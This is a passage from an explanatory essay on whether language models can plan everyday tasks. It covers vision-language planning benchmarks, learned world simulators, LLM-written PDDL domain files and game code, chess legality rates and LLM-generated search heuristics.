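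A planner could also skip the simulator and reason directly from pictures. *Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is different from the older Blocksworld test *PlanBench*, tested this with 699 questions and 28 vision-language models. The models answered in words, so their scores did not depend on how well a robot could carry out a plan. Spatial questions involved mirrors or several views of a scene. Questions about time covered the order of events or the progress of a recipe. Planning questions included finding a route and rearranging objects. Guessing would score 6.5% overall.

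| Model | Space | Time | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 66.4% | 78.1% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.5% | 78.6% | 63.5% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 69.5% | 73.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5% | 49.1% | 63.5% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 57.1% | 43.9% | 46.4% |

Four of these five models scored lowest on spatial tasks. Qwen3.8-Max put actions into a valid order 92% of the time, but it was right only 38% of the time when it had to count objects across several pictures without counting any twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the others at planning from pictures, although it had beaten the classical planners on competition tasks when it received the state as a PDDL file. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but planning from pictures also requires the model to work out the state, which the PDDL file provides.

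Reasoning in writing fits this pattern, raising planning scores by an average of 31.1 points and spatial scores by 15.2 among ten models that could answer with or without it. Extra pictures could even reduce accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B answered 90.9% of one set of spatial questions correctly from a single helpful view, but only 68.2% after Feng and colleagues added four misleading ones.

These scores do not show the best that current systems can do, because the test did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. The test is also weak evidence of whether models can recognize unstated preconditions. The ordering questions, for example, included the constraints that the plan had to satisfy.

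### Is a learned simulator still a narrow one?

Genie 3 does not fit the definition of a narrow simulator, because nobody gave it a list of possible objects or a rule for how furniture floats. It is still a simulator, but it captures much of what any adult knows about how the world looks and behaves. Like Battaglia and colleagues' block-tower experiments, this counts against any version of the claim that treats simulators and common sense as separate.

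The way these systems were trained is evidence that planning across domains requires broad knowledge of the world. Waymo turned to Genie 3 because a simulator trained only on Waymo's own driving was too narrow for rare events. The Minecraft model could handle the Nether only after training on video of it. In both cases, the simulator became more general because its training data was broader.

These simulators still support only a narrow range of actions. V-JEPA 2 predicts the effects of moving, turning, opening and closing one gripper. Genie 3 can show an airport, but an agent inside it can do little more than move around, which Parker-Holder and Fruchter list as a limitation. A traveller in such a world could not phone the airline or borrow a neighbour's car.

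### Goals, other people and the missing days

A learned simulator also does not supply the goal. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that Genie 3 has no information about what an agent inside it is trying to do. People chose the photographs for the robot arm and the subtasks for Minecraft. Someone planning an errand has to choose intermediate goals without such help and notice when two goals conflict. A Waymo faced such a conflict when it had to both yield to a school bus and stay out of its way.

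Other people's intentions are also difficult for a simulator learned from video. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe interactions between several independent agents as an unsolved research problem. Waymo's engineers can specify how other road users behave in a simulation, but then the engineers supply the knowledge of what a driver or an officer is likely to do. A model can learn from video how people usually act, for example that pedestrians wait at the kerb. Video is less helpful when the same behaviour can have different reasons. A neighbour who has not arrived with the car may be stuck in traffic, in which case the traveller should wait, or may have forgotten, in which case the traveller should call a taxi.

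Finally, errands can last for days. The suitcase was missing for three days, 27,000 times as long as Dreamer 4's memory. A longer memory would help with places a camera can revisit, but no camera followed the suitcase, so a planner would still need the rule about closed containers.

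## Can a general reasoner build the narrow simulator it needs?

The rule about closed containers takes one line to write, and a planner that has it can skip simulating three days of baggage handling. A system could therefore write a small simulator for each task, with only the objects, actions and rules that matter, instead of learning one simulator for everything. A language model would use its everyday knowledge to write the simulator, and a classical planner or a tree search would then plan with it, applying every rule exactly. If this worked reliably, narrow simulators' lack of common sense would matter much less, since only the language model writing them would need it.

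### From a request to a plan

Suppose someone asks a one-armed household robot to move a book from the shelf to the desk, and a mug is on top of the book. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write PDDL for a robot like this. The example below simplifies a mistake GPT-4 made.

The language model first has to work out which facts to keep track of, such as where the robot is, what rests on what and whether the hand is free. It can then write an action for picking something up:

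```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters   (?o - object ?f - furniture)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?f) (on ?o ?f) (hand-empty))
  :effect       (and (holding ?o) (not (on ?o ?f)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

The file also needs actions for moving around, putting things down and taking one object off another. Given the starting positions and the goal, a planner finds four steps: go to the shelf, pick up the book, go to the desk, put the book down. A validator then confirms that each action's preconditions are true when the action starts and that the book ends up on the desk.

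In a real house, the mug would probably end up on the floor. Guan and colleagues had people report such errors in plain English, and GPT-4 changed the file. Here it would add a precondition that nothing is on top of the object:

```
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?f) (on ?o ?f) (hand-empty) (clear ?o))
```

The planner now finds six steps, because the robot has to take the mug off the book and put it on the shelf first. Nobody has to correct the new plan by hand, and the repaired action will work for any other stack of objects.

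### Counting the mistakes

GPT-4 wrote one action at a time from a short description and kept a list of the facts it had defined. It then rewrote all the actions using the complete list, since a later action can introduce a fact that an earlier one missed. For example, GPT-4 might not account for closed cupboards until it has written the action for opening one. Rewriting did not always help, and GPT-4 overlooked objects on top of other objects even when the list included facts about stacking.

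Graduate students who knew PDDL marked the errors in all 41 actions. The third column counts the parameters and conditions in the corrected files.

| Domain | Actions | Parameters and conditions | Errors | Errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 22 | 271 | 53 | 20 |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 6 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| Tyreworld (changing tyres) | 13 | 108 | 4 | 4 |

Only three of the 59 errors were in the syntax, and the other 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. The household domain is the closest to an errand, and its error rate was about five times as high as in the other two. Some of its errors were harmless, such as redundant conditions, and the other two domains are standard planning examples that GPT-4 may have seen in training. GPT-4 eventually corrected everything, but people had to send it 59 messages about the factual errors.

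With the corrected files, the classical planner Fast Downward found valid plans for 95% of the household tasks and all of the logistics tasks. GPT-4 planning alone solved 15% and 0%, which rose to 48% and 33% when a validator pointed out the errors in its plans up to eight times per task. Today's models plan far better than GPT-4 did, so this gap is now mainly of historical interest. The count of errors in the files is more useful, because later studies have mostly reported only whether the final plans worked.

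### Turning a game into a program

When a model writes a simulator for a game, records of play can be used to check it without a person. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in plain English and records of five games. The model wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, computes the next position and scores the result. Each recorded move tested whether the program could compute the position after the move from the position before it. Whenever a test failed, Gemini received the error message and tried again. A tree search then used the finished program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each one.

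The researchers tested Gemini on ten games, including four they invented so that it could not have seen them in training. For the five games without hidden information, including a new variant of chess, Gemini needed an average of 2 to 17 calls, depending on the game, to write a program that passed every test. On 10,000 new moves per game, four of the programs made no errors and the backgammon program was wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

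Lehrach and colleagues then had the search play against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. The comparison is unusually clean because the same language model wrote the rules and played against the search. Its rules for the chess variant were correct, but as a player it lost all 200 games, 189 of them by failing to make a legal move. In Connect Four it also lost all 200, but only three by forfeit, so the search won almost all of those games by playing better. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found a similar gap in Connect Four, where the search won 29 games to 1. All of that paper's experiments cost about $2 in total.

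Hidden information makes the program harder to write. In a card game, the program must also generate possibilities for the cards a player can't see. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes the extra function needed, which produces a complete game history consistent with everything the player has observed. Lehrach and colleagues' approach still matched or beat Gemini's own play in four of the five hidden-information games.

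One of those four was gin rummy, but only because Gemini forfeited almost every game. Gin rummy has a complicated, multi-stage scoring procedure, and after 500 calls the program still got more than a fifth of the test moves wrong. Against a search that used the correct rules, the program forfeited 94% of its games. An errand has far more special cases than gin rummy, and it comes without a rulebook or recorded moves to test against.

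Newer models may need less of this scaffolding. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the system built working models of the mechanics of unfamiliar games as it played, developed a compact algebraic notation, and built its own tools.

### Do language models still make illegal chess moves?

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (mid-2025), Marcus used chess to argue that language models do not form a proper model of the world. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it tried to make that move in a game. OpenAI's o3 tried to capture with a pinned pawn, which would have exposed its own king. Computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3 to make illegal moves after as few as four moves. Marcus's explanation was that openings are easy to imitate because so many games start the same way, while later positions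 are usually new, so a player has to keep track of the board.

The best models have improved a lot since then. In chessbenchllm's leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, 99.8% of the moves by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort were legal. Its rating of 2243, based on only 13 games, is roughly that of a strong club player. Gemini 4 Argon made no illegal moves in six games. A system without any usable model of the board probably could not play like this.

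The test is easier than playing from memory, however, because chessbenchllm gives the model the current position and the earlier moves on every turn and allows one retry after an illegal move. Results also depend heavily on the set-up. This leaderboard rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2178, whereas another, ChessBench, rates it at 1149, according to a summary by Claude in a blog post by jonathan (2026), *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*.

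Even a small error rate adds up over a long plan. If each move has a 99.8% chance of being legal, independently of the others, the chance of at least one illegal attempt in 40 moves is:

```
1 − 0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 0.08
```

A correct move generator never produces an illegal move, however long the game lasts. It also takes much less compute to run, which matters when a search must examine thousands of positions.

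A narrow network can supply the skill as well as the rules. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes Queen, a system that Princeton researchers built by connecting a small language model to a chess engine's neural network. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen was rated 2697, grandmaster level. Without the engine's network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

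### Writing hints for the search

A language model can also help a planner without writing or changing the rules. Before comparing language models with classical planners, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested this in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*. They started from finished PDDL files and asked language models for a heuristic to guide the search, in the form of a Python function that estimates how many steps remain before the goal. For each of eight domains, they requested 25 functions, tried them on small practice tasks and kept the best one.

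The function that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Blocksworld adds one for each misplaced block and two for each block on top of it, so a misplaced block under three others adds 7. In the Spanner domain, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, collecting single-use spanners to tighten nuts at the far end. DeepSeek-R1's function assigns a different spanner to each nut and adds a large penalty if too few are left. The standard estimate ignores anything that actions make false, so it treats one spanner as enough for all the nuts. The worker may then walk past needed spanners and be unable to go back for them.

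DeepSeek-R1's functions solved 373 of 720 test tasks, compared with 243 for the standard estimate in the same planner. The best of six general estimates solved 324, even though it ran in a much faster planner. In Spanner, DeepSeek-R1's functions solved 70 of 90 tasks, while each of the general estimates solved 30. The experiments cost about $7 in total.

These functions are a form of strategy knowledge, although each is specific to one domain. Mistakes in them are much less dangerous than mistakes in the rules. A bad estimate can misdirect the search until time runs out, but it can't produce an invalid plan, because the search only takes steps that the PDDL file allows. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) relies on the same safeguard for problems with numerical quantities.

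### Repairing the file automatically

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove people from the process altogether. Their system takes a request in plain English and writes a structured list of who is involved, what they want and what limits them. It then turns this list into PDDL and runs a planner. A language model reads the error messages and chooses a specialised prompt for the next repair, such as one that fixes syntax or one that checks whether events are in a possible order. The model can also write a new prompt to suit the problem. After up to four rounds, the system translates the plan back into English.

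The researchers released the system in December 2025 and later tested it with newer models. The table gives success rates on four *PlanBench* domains and three sets of scheduling problems from Google's Natural Plan benchmark.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
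| Blocksworld, misleading names | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Logistics, disguised names | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Calendar scheduling | 83% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| Meeting planning | 85% | 81% | 84% | 84% |
| Trip planning | 5% | 3% | 98% | 98% |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on the *PlanBench* tasks but did not help Gemini 3 Flash, which could already solve nearly all of them. Translating a problem into PDDL can also make results worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% of hard Sokoban puzzles without the planner and only 20% with it.

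La Malfa and colleagues inspected the benchmark's answers because GPT-5.4 scored very low on trip planning. If a traveller spends three days in Paris and flies to Rome on the third, the answer key counts that day towards both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only towards Paris, so their trips did not match the key. The key's convention is debatable, and unrealistic for a long flight. They also found calendar problems with several suitable meeting times but only one in the key, so a correct answer could be marked wrong.

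GPT-5-mini graded each plan by comparing it with the key. When it graded the same set of plans three times, the success rate varied by as much as 12 points, so the small differences in the table mean little. A validator would give the same result every time, but it would only check whether a plan fits the file and could not determine how to count a travel day.

### A valid plan for the wrong problem

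The *PlanBench* descriptions state the rules of each domain, so the high scores show that current models can translate rules that someone has given them. An errand leaves much of this unsaid. A language model that overlooked the obvious requirement in the car wash question might write this:

```
(:action walk
  :parameters   (?p - person ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (at ?p ?from)
  :effect       (and (at ?p ?to) (not (at ?p ?from))))

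(:action wash
  :parameters   (?p - person ?c - car ?w - car-wash)
  :precondition (at ?p ?w)
  :effect       (clean ?c))
```

The person and the car start at home, and the goal is a clean car. Even if the file includes driving, the shortest plan is to walk to the car wash and wash the car, which is still at home. The syntax is correct, the planner finds the best possible plan, and the validator approves it. The only mistake is that the precondition of washing checks the location of the person, `?p`, instead of the car, `?c`.

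Errors that make a file too strict are easier to catch. If the language model had forgotten to include driving but had required the car to be at the car wash, the planner would have reported that no plan exists, and a repair could have begun. A file that is too permissive triggers no such report. The planner may even be more likely to choose a plan that relies on the error, since a missing requirement often makes a plan shorter.

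The tests that Lehrach and colleagues used could catch the mistake only if someone had recorded a person standing in a car wash while their dirty car stayed at home. La Malfa and colleagues' system uses a prompt to check the file against the original request, but the request doesn't mention where the car has to be. The language model has to supply that fact from its own knowledge, at the right moment, just as it would if it answered directly.

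Writing the file may make this more likely. The format has a place for preconditions, so the model has to state what each action needs, and Jo found that making a model state the task first greatly improved its answers to the car wash question. But GPT-4 also had to write preconditions for the household robot, and it still failed to account for objects on top of other objects.

The file can also leave out preferences. In Guan and colleagues' household tasks, the classical planner sometimes left a knife on top of a toaster. Nothing in the file ruled this out, and the plans still reached their goals. GPT-4 rarely suggested anything like this, although far fewer of its plans worked.

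A simple automatic check could flag the car wash file, because the wash action changes a car that its preconditions don't mention. The same check would not flag the drive action from the airport problem, because its preconditions mention the car, even though they omit its fuel.
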